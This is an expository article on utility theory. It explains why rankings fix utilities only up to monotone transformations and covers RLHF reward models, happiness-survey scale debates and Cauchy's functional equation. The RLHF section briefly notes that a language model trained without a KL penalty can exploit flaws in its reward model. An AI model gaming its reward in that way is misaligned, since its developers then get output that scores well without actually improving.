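# Why Pairwise Comparisons Identify a Utility Only up to a Monotone Transformation

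## What does a pairwise comparison record, and what is a utility?

A pairwise comparison is a judgement about which of two items is better. Psychologists use such comparisons to study sensation and taste, economists use them to describe what people want, and AI developers use them to train language models on human opinion. People who collect comparisons usually want to summarise them by giving each item a number, with higher numbers for better items. Economists call these numbers utilities. Comparisons determine the order of the utilities. They give much less information about the distances between them, and how much they give depends on the kind of item compared.

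Suppose a judge reads three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 agree with all three judgements, and so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. Her judgements give no reason to choose one set of scores over the other, even though the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C in the first set and 98 times as large in the second.

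Three answers, A, B and C, form three pairs. Each comparison has two possible results (leaving ties aside), so there are eight possible records. Six of these match the six ways to rank the answers. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. A complete record therefore matches at most one ranking, and it doesn't show how much better one answer is than another.

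A judge can compare answers to a question, bundles of goods, stretches of behaviour, or lotteries. A lottery yields one of several outcomes with stated probabilities.

### Preference relations and utility functions

We write x ≽ y when the judge considers x at least as good as y. Together, these facts make up her preference relation. She strictly prefers x to y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. Theorists usually require the relation to have two properties.

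The first is completeness, which requires that for any items x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most applications of preference logic assume this, although in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. A judge comparing a sonnet with a tax calculation may have no view about which is better. If the labelling form requires her to choose one, her answer will be recorded in the same way as an answer that reflects a real preference.

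The other requirement is transitivity, which means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. No scores can represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. A group can produce cycles even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) applies this old result from voting theory to AI training data: once developers pool comparisons from different annotators, there may be no single score per answer that agrees with all of them. But the numbers are ambiguous even for a single judge with complete and transitive preferences.

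A utility function u assigns a number to each item so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. With finitely many items, such a function always exists. We can build one by letting u(x) be the number of items that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is no lower than y's. If x is strictly better than y, x's count is higher by at least one, because x is included in its own count but not in y's. For the three answers, this gives 3, 2 and 1. The equal gaps between these numbers come from the counting method, not from anything the judge reported.

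Early utility theorists hoped to measure satisfaction itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how economists gave up this goal. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should keep to comparisons of better and worse. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to remove utility magnitudes from economics entirely. Yet Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised formal tools that use choices between gambles to represent magnitudes of preference.

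### Three kinds of scale

Psychologists had a similar dispute over whether anyone can measure human sensation. A British committee of 19 members spent most of the 1930s on the question and ended as divided as it began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. Apart from numbers used only as labels, like those on football shirts, he distinguished three kinds of scale.

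| What the numbers carry | Permitted transformations | Everyday instance | A statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only (ordinal scale) | Every strictly increasing map | Positions in a race | Ann finished ahead of Bo |
| Order and differences (interval scale) | t becomes ct + d, with c > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Monday's rise was twice Tuesday's |
| Order, differences and ratios (ratio scale) | t becomes ct, with c > 0 | Length | This rope is twice as long as that one |

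A monotone transformation is a strictly increasing map. Some writers also count order-reversing maps as monotone, but here the word always means increasing. The map in the second row is a positive affine transformation, which changes the unit and the zero, and the one in the third is a positive linear scaling, which changes only the unit. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit shows the difference. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two gaps are equal to each other on either scale, but 20 is twice 10, while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale.

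Monotone transformations are a far larger class than the other two, and they need not follow any formula. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) give the example of a map that sends 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993. An ordinal scale allows this map because it preserves the order. They also point out that you can't determine the scale type from the numbers alone. Someone who sees only the list 3, 2, 1 can't tell whether the equal gaps mean anything without knowing what the numbers represent and how. The same is true of a computer model's scores, even if they are printed to four decimal places.

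Ordinal information is what stays true under every monotone transformation, such as the fact that A is best. Cardinal information is what stays true under positive affine transformations but not under all monotone ones. The standard example is a ratio of differences. The gap between answers A and B divided by the gap between B and C is 1 on the first list and 98 on the second, so no change of unit and zero can turn one list into the other.

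### What unlimited data would leave open

Statisticians call the trouble with the two lists a lack of identifiability. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) reports that they roughly agree that a quantity is identifiable when different values of it always produce different distributions of data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) puts the idea in a form that suits utilities. In this form, the data source is a function f that takes the judge's true utility u and returns f(u), everything that an endless supply of this kind of data would contain. If two utilities u and v have f(u) = f(v), no amount of such data can separate them.

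In the opening example, f takes a list of scores and returns the table of who beats whom. It returns the same table for (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1). A data source identifies the utility up to a class of transformations when the functions consistent with unlimited data are exactly those obtained by applying a transformation in the class to the true utility. When a consistent judge compares plain items, that class is the monotone transformations.

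Missing data and labelling errors are different problems from this one. If the judge has compared A with B but has not yet looked at C, another hour of her time will supply the missing comparisons. If she presses the wrong button one time in twenty, regardless of the pair, the developer can show her each pair several times and go with the majority. (Errors that become more common as two items get closer in value are a harder case, since their frequency may carry information about how far apart the items are.) Neither remedy helps choose between the two lists, because the lists already agree on every comparison she could make among the three answers.

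A better learning method does not help either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point about a related ambiguity, in which the same choices could reflect what the judge values, what she noticed, or what she picks by default. These explanations fit the data equally well, so a larger model or more of the same labels cannot by itself recover the judge's considered ranking. A Bayesian prior, meaning a set of assumptions about which explanations are likely before any data come in, fails for the same reason. It will select an answer, but since the data cannot distinguish between the explanations, the choice among them comes from the prior.

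Some facts about a utility are identifiable even when the utility is not. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call a function of the unknown identifiable if it has the same value for all candidates that the data cannot distinguish. By this definition, the comparisons identify which answer is best but not the ratio of the two gaps. Whether the ambiguity does any harm therefore depends on how the utility is used. Skalse and colleagues represent the use as a second function g, and the ambiguity is harmless if f(u) = f(v) implies g(u) = g(v). For example, someone who only wants to show users the best of three answers can use any list that fits the comparisons.

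### Training from human feedback

The question has become pressing because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that its outputs earn more of a numerical reward. Nobody knows how to write down the reward for a request like "write a helpful answer", so developers learn one from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, using around 10,000 examples. Annotators then compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training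 makes high-scoring answers more likely. Current systems go through many more stages, including training on problems where a program can check the answer, but they still learn from preferences.

The step from comparisons to scores relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

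The log-odds that one answer is chosen over another equal the first answer's score minus the second's. Equal scores therefore give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because only differences enter the formula.

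The formula turns the frequency of a choice into a distance, which the ranking lacked, but it does so by assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) warn in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real comparison data may violate the model. How far human inconsistency can reveal the size of a preference is a separate question. Annotators sometimes report the size directly. Lambert mentions early projects that asked for degrees of preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers kept only the direction when they trained the reward model.

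The last step of the recipe treats the scores as quantities. Write π for the language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each answer to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × (distance of π from the starting model),

where the average runs over prompts and over the answers that π gives to them. The distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain why developers add it: without the penalty, the language model can drift far from its starting point and exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving.

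The data are comparisons, but the objective is an average of numerical scores. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, regard this as an identification problem that persists however many comparisons are collected. For example, suppose one system gives answer A half the time and C half the time, while another always gives B. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1, the two systems tie with an average of 2. If the scores are 100, 2 and 1, the first wins by 50.5 to 2. If they are 3, 2.9 and 1, which fits the judge's ranking equally well, the second wins by 2.9 to 2. An unconstrained system would give A every time under any of these scores. The sizes of the scores matter when something prevents that, such as the penalty, or a limit on the model's abilities that forces it to do worse on one prompt to do better on another.

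Stevens described the general difficulty in 1946. An item at the median of a group stays there under every order-preserving change of the numbers, but an item at the mean stays there only under a change of unit and zero. He still conceded that researchers often got fruitful results by averaging ordinal scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human feedback, which can produce useful policies even though the data only partly identify the underlying reward.

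The judge could also compare the two systems directly, which is equivalent to comparing B with a coin flip between A and C. Her answer would again only rank the two options. But if she values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, a strict preference for B would rule out both of the original lists, (100, 2, 1) and (3, 2, 1), but not (3, 2.9, 1).

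## Why does a ranking leave every monotone transformation open?

The judge in the opening example ranked three answers, and the utilities (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both fit her ranking. A ranking of any set of items leaves the same freedom to choose utilities, and a short proof shows which choices fit.

### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose a utility function u represents a judge's preferences, so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Then two things hold:

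1. If f is strictly increasing on the values that u takes, f(u) represents the same preferences.
2. If v represents the same preferences as u, then v = f(u) for some f that is strictly increasing on the values that u takes.

A strictly increasing function f preserves the order of any two numbers and keeps equal numbers equal. So f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when x ≽ y.

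For the second part, we construct f. For each value t that u takes, we pick an item x with u(x) = t and set f(t) = v(x). The choice of x doesn't matter, because if x′ also has u(x′) = t, the judge is indifferent between x and x′, so v(x′) = v(x). If u(x) = s and u(y) = t with s < t, the judge strictly prefers y to x, so v(x) < v(y), which means f(s) < f(t). Hence f is strictly increasing, and v(x) = f(u(x)) for every item x by construction.

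In the example, f sends 1 to 1, 2 to 2 and 3 to 100. It is undefined at 2.5 because no answer scores 2.5. With a finite list, we can always extend f to an increasing function on the whole number line, but with infinitely many items this is sometimes impossible. Suppose the items are the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better, and let u(x) = x and v(x) = x/(1 − x). Since v(x) grows without bound as x approaches 1, an increasing extension of the f that turns u into v would need a value at 1 larger than every number. The theorem therefore covers only the values that u takes.

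f also need not be continuous. Suppose the items are the numbers from 0 to 2, again with higher numbers better. Let u(x) = x, and let v(x) equal x up to 1 and x + 1 above it. Both functions give the same ranking, but the f that turns u into v jumps at 1. If u and v are both continuous and the items form a connected set (roughly, a set in one piece), then f has no jumps, because a strictly increasing map from one interval onto another cannot skip a value, though f can still bend as sharply as we like.

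With n strictly ranked items, choosing a utility means choosing the lowest score and n − 1 gaps between neighboring scores. The ranking requires only that the gaps be positive. Ten answers, for example, have nine gaps. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes the lowest score and one gap, which leaves eight gaps open. If the judge only compares answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own lowest score and gaps to choose. The proof used only the order of the items, and far fewer transformations would qualify if they also had to preserve sums.

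### When does a utility exist?

The theorem relates one utility to another, but it doesn't guarantee that a utility exists. We have seen that a cycle rules one out, and that a complete and transitive relation over finitely many items guarantees one. The same guarantee holds when the items form an infinite list x₁, x₂, x₃, …. We give the items weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let u(x) be the total weight of the items that x is at least as good as. This total never exceeds 1, and a better item has a strictly larger total. Since we can list all finite texts, a judge with complete and transitive preferences over written answers has a utility.

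A ranking of an uncountable set may have no utility. Suppose accuracy and brevity can each take any value from 0 to 1, and the judge always prefers the more accurate answer, using brevity only to break ties. If a utility existed, then at each level of accuracy the briefest answer would score higher than the longest, and a rational number would lie between the two scores. That number would be different at each level, because every answer at a higher level would outscore every answer at a lower one. But there are uncountably many levels of accuracy and only countably many rational numbers, so these preferences have no utility.

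The missing condition is order-density. It requires a countable set of items such that, whenever the judge strictly prefers x to y, some z in the set satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. *Ordinal utility differences* (Baccelli, 2023) cites the standard result that a utility exists exactly when the relation is complete, transitive and order-dense in a suitable sense. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that, for bundles of goods, continuity can replace order-density. If small enough changes to two bundles never overturn a strict preference between them, a continuous utility exists. The judge above violates continuity, because the slightest loss of accuracy outweighs any gain in brevity.

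### Which claims does a ranking support?

A ranking supports only ordinal information, so we can test any claim about scores by asking whether it stays true under every monotone transformation.

Squaring the scores 3, 2 and 1 for answers A, B and C gives 9, 4 and 1, which keeps them in the same order. A still has the maximum score and B still has the median. But B's score, which was equal to the mean, is now below the mean of 4.67. The gaps between adjacent scores were equal and are now 5 and 3, and the ratio of A's score to B's has risen from 1.5 to 2.25. Subtracting 2 from each original score is also a monotone transformation, and it makes B's score zero, so the ratio is undefined. Of these properties, only having the maximum score and having the median score are preserved by every monotone transformation. With an even number of items, the median is usually the mean of the two middle scores,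 which depends on more than the ranking. Choosing the lower of the two middle items avoids this problem.

Comparisons between means can also reverse, as they did for the two systems in the previous section. Suppose one batch of answers has scores of 1 and 5, and another has 2.9 and 2.9. The first batch has the higher mean, 3 against 2.9. Replacing every score with its square root preserves the judge's ranking of the individual answers, but the means become 1.62 and 1.70, so the second batch now has the higher mean.

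To see when this can happen, notice that every score is the lowest score plus the gaps beneath it. A group's mean is therefore the lowest score plus, for each gap, the size of the gap times the share of the group that lies above it. For two groups this gives

difference in means = sum over gaps of (size of gap) × (difference in the shares above it).

In the example, half of the first batch is at 1 and half is at 5, while all of the second batch is at 2.9. The lower gap, from 1 to 2.9, is 1.9, and the upper gap, from 2.9 to 5, is 2.1. The first batch's mean is therefore higher by half of 2.1 minus half of 1.9, or 0.1. Taking square roots shrinks the upper gap to 0.53 and the lower one to 0.70, so the first batch's mean becomes lower than the second's.

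A monotone transformation can give the gaps any positive sizes. So the order of two groups' means stays the same under every monotone transformation exactly when one group has at least as large a share as the other above every gap, and a larger share above some gap. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each group has the larger share above some gap, we can reverse the order of the means by stretching a gap above which the group with the lower mean has the larger share.

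### Happiness surveys

Economists have debated this problem in happiness surveys. Interviewers ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers often code the replies as 3, 2 and 1 and compare averages. The replies aren't pairwise comparisons, but they too provide only an order. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

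Bond and Lang's argument also depends on differences among people who give the same reply. In an example from their 2016 draft, 20 per cent of group 1 are very happy, 60 per cent pretty happy and 20 per cent not too happy, while the shares in group 2 are 28, 53 and 19 per cent. Group 2 has the larger share above each of the two boundaries between replies, so no recoding that keeps the replies in order can give group 1 the higher average. But if happiness follows a bell curve in each group, as researchers commonly assume, and the boundaries are set at 0 and 1, group 1 has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, and group 2 has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because group 2 is more spread out, a larger share of it falls in the far lower tail, and the cumulative curves cross at about the 13th percentile.

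If the curves cross, some monotone transformation reverses the order of the means. Bond and Lang replace each level of happiness h with −exp(−ch), where c is a positive number. This function is strictly increasing, but it stretches differences among the unhappy and compresses them among the happy. The transformed mean of a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s is −exp(−cm + c²s²/2), so a wider spread lowers it. In the example, group 1 has the higher transformed mean once c exceeds about 1.75. Two bell curves cross whenever their spreads differ, and estimated spreads from large samples are practically never equal.

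Bond and Lang then reversed nine well-known findings. In their 2018 appendix, Nigeria is the happiest of 59 countries if happiness has a long upper tail, about as skewed as wealth in the United States. Nigeria is the least happy if the lower tail is similarly long instead. The appendix also revisits an estimate of how much unemployment and inflation reduce happiness. If happiness follows a bell curve, one percentage point of unemployment does as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. With a modest upper tail, the two are equally harmful, and with a longer one, the estimated effect of unemployment on happiness becomes positive.

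Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many of these reversals are implausible. If no recoding of the replies can produce a reversal, they regard one that relies on differences within a category as highly speculative. If recoding can produce one, they ask how uneven the gaps between categories would have to be. In American data from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were very happy and not too happy both fell as national income per head rose. Average happiness falls slightly if the gaps are equal, but rises if the lower gap is more than 2.11 times the upper one. The fall is not statistically significant, and neither is the rise, even if the upper gap is zero.

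Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to set sliders to show how far apart they took the points of a life-satisfaction scale to be. On a measure of unevenness from 0 (all gaps equal) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole scale), the average was between 0.15 and 0.20. They then re-ran the regressions from 73 published papers. For about 60 per cent of the estimates, some monotone transformation could reverse the sign, but this fell to about 25 per cent if the unevenness stayed within that range. Estimates that were statistically significant to begin with hardly ever changed sign within it.

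The estimated sizes were much less stable. In a large American survey, the extra income needed to make up for unemployment was about $226,000 a year if the gaps were assumed equal. Allowing an unevenness of 0.20 gave a range of $186,000 to $312,000. The slider results make Bond and Lang's more extreme transformations less believable, but only by adding people's own reports of distance, which the original replies did not contain.

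*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) proposes comparing medians, which doesn't require knowing the distances between replies. Monotone transformations preserve the order of medians, so all nine findings stand if we read them as claims about medians. In a bell curve the median equals the mean, so the median member of group 2 is happier than the median member of group 1 under any such transformation. We still need to assume something about the shape of the distribution to locate a median inside a category of replies. And a policymaker who cares about the total effect of unemployment may not be satisfied with its effect on the median person.

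### Ordinalism

Pareto and Hicks were also content with an order, but because their theory of demand required nothing more. Earlier economists had derived demand from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that each extra apple adds less satisfaction than the one before. This idea fails the test above because, if a consumer simply prefers more apples to fewer, the square root and the square of the number of apples both represent her preferences, yet the utility added by each extra apple falls under the square root and grows under the square.

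The rate at which a person would trade apples for bananas stays the same when we replace a smooth utility u by f(u), where f is smooth and its slope f′ is positive. This rate equals the marginal utility of apples divided by the marginal utility of bananas. By the chain rule, the replacement multiplies both marginal utilities by f′(u), which cancels in the ratio. Economists could therefore study trade-offs without measuring amounts of satisfaction.

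Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, break the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three tenets:

1. Utility functions are only a formal representation of preferences.
2. Preferences only order the options.
3. Choices only inform an observer about that order.

The first two together imply that a utility is unique only up to a monotone transformation. The first alone is not enough, because a person's preferences might include more than an order. She might, for instance, prefer coffee to tea more strongly than she prefers tea to water, and fewer transformations would preserve a utility that also represented the strength of her preferences.

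Pareto remarked that a consumer can know whether moving from one basket of goods to another would please her more than some other move, but he thought such judgements too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the remark in 1934, and two years later the mathematician Franz Alt put axioms on an ordering of such moves and derived a utility that allows far fewer transformations than an ordinal one. R. G. D. Allen objected that choices could never express these judgements and that only introspection or questioning could support them. Baccelli and Mongin see the third tenet in this objection. They argue that one can reject this tenet too, and they credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with trying to base comparisons of differences on choices.

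### Which differences does an order rank?

Baccelli shows that an order alone determines some comparisons between differences in utility, although ordinalists often say that such differences have no meaning when all we have is an order. If a judge ranks four items a, c, d, b from best to worst, then u(a) − u(b) is larger than u(c) − u(d) for every utility that fits the ranking, because c and d both lie between a and b. An order also determines any comparison between an improvement and a worsening, since one difference is positive and the other negative.

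He checks whether each of the 24 strict rankings of four items a, b, c and d determines which is larger, u(a) − u(b) or u(c) − u(d).

| How the two differences lie | Rankings | Does the order settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| One positive, one negative | 12 | Yes, by sign |
| Same sign, one inside the other | 4 | Yes, by nesting |
| Same sign, one entirely above the other | 4 | No |
| Same sign, partly overlapping | 4 | No |

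The order leaves the comparison open in eight cases, or one third of the total. The cases where the two differences overlap reduce to the cases where they are separate. If the ranking is a, c, b, d, for example, both differences include the stretch from c to b, so we can subtract it and compare the gap between a and c with the gap between b and d. Those gaps don't touch, so a monotone transformation can make either one larger.

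These figures overstate how much an order reveals about size. In half of the rankings, the question is settled by the signs of the differences, which only show which item of each pair is better. If we ignore direction and ask which pair is further apart, the order determines the answer in only eight of the 24 rankings, those in which both items of one pair rank between the two items of the other.

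On Baccelli's account, a ranking settles some comparisons of utility differences, and these comparisons obey the usual axioms for measuring differences, such as transitivity and the rule that adjoining differences combine consistently. The only structural property they lack is completeness, because some pairs of differences remain unranked.

A single comparison contains no information about the relative sizes of differences in utility, but if a judge who prefers A to B ranks C between them, the gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between A and C. Kenneth Arrow's theory of voting requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. Baccelli, following an argument David Mayston made in 1974, observes that this condition discards the information about differences in the members' full rankings.

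## When must a monotone transformation that respects addition be linear?

Suppose a judge values three items at 1, 2 and 2.9, and values any bundle of them at the sum of its parts. She prefers the first two items together, worth 3, to the third, worth 2.9. Squaring is monotone for positive numbers, so the squares 1, 4 and 8.41 rank the single items as before. But if we add the squares to value the pair, we get 5, which ranks it below the third item.

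We could instead square the value of each whole bundle. The pair then gets 9, which is still more than 8.41, so her ranking of the bundles stays the same, as the uniqueness theorem guarantees. But the values no longer add up, because 9 is not the sum of 1 and 4. Squaring breaks either the order or the additivity, and so do most other monotone transformations.

To see which ones don't, let u and v both be additive, and let both represent her ranking of the bundles. By the uniqueness theorem, v = f(u) for some strictly increasing f. Take two bundles with no item in common, worth s and t under u. Together they are worth s + t under u, and therefore f(s + t) under v. But v is additive too, so together they are also worth f(s) + f(t) under v. Hence

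f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t)

for the values of any two bundles that she can combine. How much freedom an additive utility has depends on which increasing functions satisfy this equation.

### Cauchy's equation

Augustin-Louis Cauchy solved the equation for continuous functions in 1821, and Gaston Darboux later solved it for monotone ones. Reem (2010), in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*, finds an earlier, less rigorous use of the equation in a discussion of the areas of rectangles in a 1794 book by Adrien-Marie Legendre. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, gives a proof for monotone functions that goes from whole numbers to fractions and then to all real numbers. Here is the proof for an f defined on every number from 0 upwards.

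1. Since f(0) = f(0 + 0) = f(0) + f(0), we have f(0) = 0.
2. Adding t to itself gives f(2t) = 2f(t), then f(3t) = f(2t) + f(t) = 3f(t), and in general f(nt) = nf(t) for every whole number n.
3. Since n copies of 1/n make 1, f(1/n) = f(1)/n. Taking m copies of 1/n gives f(m/n) = (m/n)f(1). So f(q) = qf(1) for every rational q.
4. The number √2 is irrational, but it lies between 1.41 and 1.42. Because f is increasing, f(√2) lies between 1.41f(1) and 1.42f(1), and further decimals bring the two bounds as close together as we like. The same squeeze works for any real number t, so f(t) = tf(1).

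Writing c for f(1), we get f(t) = ct, and c is positive because f(1) must exceed f(0). So if an additive utility takes every positive value, only its unit is arbitrary, which makes it a ratio scale in Stevens's classification.

We use monotonicity only in the last step, and a much weaker condition would suffice. A lemma in *Monotone Hadwiger Theorems on Spherical and Hyperbolic Convex Sets* (2026) requires only that f be bounded above or below on one short interval. If every item is better than nothing, an additive v meets this condition because it never falls below 0. In that case we don't have to assume that f is increasing, because if s < t, then f(t) = f(s) + f(t − s), and f(t − s) is positive.

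### Solutions that ignore the order

Without such a condition, the equation has other solutions. For example, consider the numbers of the form p + q√2, where p and q are rational. Because √2 is irrational, each of these numbers determines its own p and q, so we can define f(p + q√2) = p − q. Adding two of the numbers adds their p's and their q's, so f respects addition. It sends every rational number to itself, but it sends √2 to −1 and 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005, to 169.

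In 1905 Georg Hamel found all the solutions on the real line using what we now call a Hamel basis. This is a set of real numbers such that we can write every real number in exactly one way as a finite sum of rational multiples of its members. We can choose the value of f freely at each member of the basis, and additivity then determines f everywhere else. Nobody can write such a basis down, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice.

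No non-linear solution is increasing, so none can be a change of utility scale. If an additive f is not linear, the ratio f(t)/t takes different values at some two nonzero numbers, so the corresponding points on the graph of f don't lie on one line through the origin. By additivity, the graph also contains all sums of rational multiples of these two points, and such sums come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane. The graph of an increasing function can't do this, since everything to the left of 1 has to stay below f(1). *Axiomatizations of Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions* (2010) contains the same result for an interval that includes 0, where a solution either has the form ct or has a graph that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the strip above and below the interval.

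According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a non-linear additive function is discontinuous at every point and not measurable, so in practice there is little risk in assuming that additive functions are linear. There is no risk if the transformation must preserve a judge's ranking of items, because it is then monotone, and every monotone additive function is linear.

### Intervals, averages and differences

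The bundles a judge can assemble have some greatest value a, so we may know f only on the interval from 0 to a. The proof still works if we divide a into n equal parts. Additivity then gives f(ma/n) = (m/n)f(a), and the squeeze gives f(t) = f(a)t/a. *Gleason-type Theorems from Cauchy's Functional Equation* (2019) derives this formula by extending f to the whole number line and applying a known theorem there.

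When the interval of item values is bounded away from 0, the equation may not constrain f at all. For example, if every item is worth between 10 and 15 and the judge compares only single items, the equation never applies, because two such values sum to at least 20. If she also compares pairs, Reem shows that f is linear again. Taking s = t gives f(2s) = 2f(s) for single items, so f((s + t)/2) is half of f(s + t), which is the average of f(s) and f(t).

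A function can preserve averages without preserving sums. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. It sends 10 and 30 to 50 and 86, which add up to 136, but it sends their sum, 40, to 104. To find every monotone function that preserves averages, we subtract a constant and let g(t) = f(t) − f(0). Averaging t with 0 shows that g(t/2) = g(t)/2, so

g(s + t) = 2g((s + t)/2) = g(s) + g(t).

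This is Cauchy's equation, so g(t) = ct and f(t) = ct + d, a positive affine transformation. For the judge who also compares pairs, f(2s) = 2f(s), so d = 0.

The same subtraction works when f preserves differences, meaning that equal steps in t always change f(t) by equal amounts. Tewolde applies this to games, where a best response is a strategy with the highest average payoff given what the opponent does. Suppose the opponent plays each of two moves half the time. One strategy earns z against the first move and w′ against the second, and the other earns w and z′. The first strategy is a best response exactly when z + w′ ≥ w + z′, which is equivalent to z − w ≥ z′ − w′. So a transformation of payoffs that preserves best responses in every game has to preserve every comparison between differences. Tewolde concludes that it must multiply each player's payoffs by a positive number and add a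 constant, which may depend on the opponents' moves.

Sums, unlike averages, determine the zero of the utility scale because adding d to every item's value raises a pair's total by 2d but a single item's by only d. If the judge compares only bundles with the same number of items, her comparisons don't determine the zero, even though her utility is additive. With bundles of three, for example, every total rises by 3d, so no comparison changes.

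### When there are too few bundles

With only a few items, the values of the bundles don't fill an interval, so the proof fails. For example, one copy of an item a and one copy of a better item b, both better than nothing, make four bundles: nothing, a, b, and the two together. Any values with 0 < u(a) < u(b) rank these bundles the same way, so u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 2 give the same ranking as u(a) = 1 and u(b) = 100.

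The function that turns the first pair of values into the second sends 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1, 100 and 101. It satisfies Cauchy's equation wherever the judge can test it, since f(1 + 2) = f(1) + f(2). Our proof also needed f(1 + 1) = f(1) + f(1), which she can't test because she has only one a. Additivity sets the value of having neither item to 0 and the value of having both to the sum of their separate values, but it doesn't determine how many times better b is than a.

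With a third item c, better than both, there are eight bundles, but the order of the single items settles every comparison except the one between c and the pair of a and b. If she prefers the pair, as the judge at the start of this section did, the values 1, 2 and 2.9 for a, b and c fit her preferences, but so do 10, 11 and 12, or 1, 100 and 100.5.

Maclagan's *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n* describes the general case geometrically. A list of values for n items is a point in n-dimensional space. For any two bundles with no item in common, the points where the bundles tie form a flat surface through the origin. These surfaces divide the space into regions, and two points give the same ranking of all the bundles exactly when they lie in the same region. If a point's ranking has no ties, the point can move slightly in any direction without changing the ranking.

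The values 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22, for instance, rank the 32 bundles of five items without a tie. Because the values are whole numbers, the totals of any two bundles differ by at least 1, so changing each value by less than 0.2 cannot reverse a comparison. The same ranking therefore allows the ratio of the second value to the first to be 1.37 or 1.49.

Psychologists and statisticians face the same ambiguity when people say which of two events is more likely but give no probabilities. Events correspond to bundles, and the probabilities of separate outcomes add. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) explains that if any probability assignment fits such a ranking, a whole convex set of them does, so a weighted average of two that fit also fits.

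A tie is more informative than a strict preference because it gives an equation. If a judge is indifferent between a and b, and also between c and the pair a and b together, every additive utility assigns a, b and c values in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2. But a judge may report a tie because they failed to notice a small difference, and then the equation holds only approximately.

Some rankings of bundles have no additive utility at all. In 1951 Bruno de Finetti asked whether one must exist if adding the same item to two bundles never changes which is better. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that it need not. The condition is enough for four items, but Maclagan gives a ranking of the bundles of five items, numbered 1 to 5, that meets the condition and includes these preferences:

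- 1 and 2 over 4
- 1 and 4 over 2 and 3
- 2 and 4 over 1 and 5
- 3 and 5 over 1, 2 and 4

Together, the preferred bundles contain items 1, 2 and 4 twice each and items 3 and 5 once each, and so do the rejected bundles. Additive values would have to give the preferred bundles a larger total than the rejected ones, but the two totals are equal, so no additive values fit the ranking. If we reverse the first preference, along with the comparisons that add the same items to both of its sides, the values 7, 10, 16, 20 and 22 fit the whole ranking.

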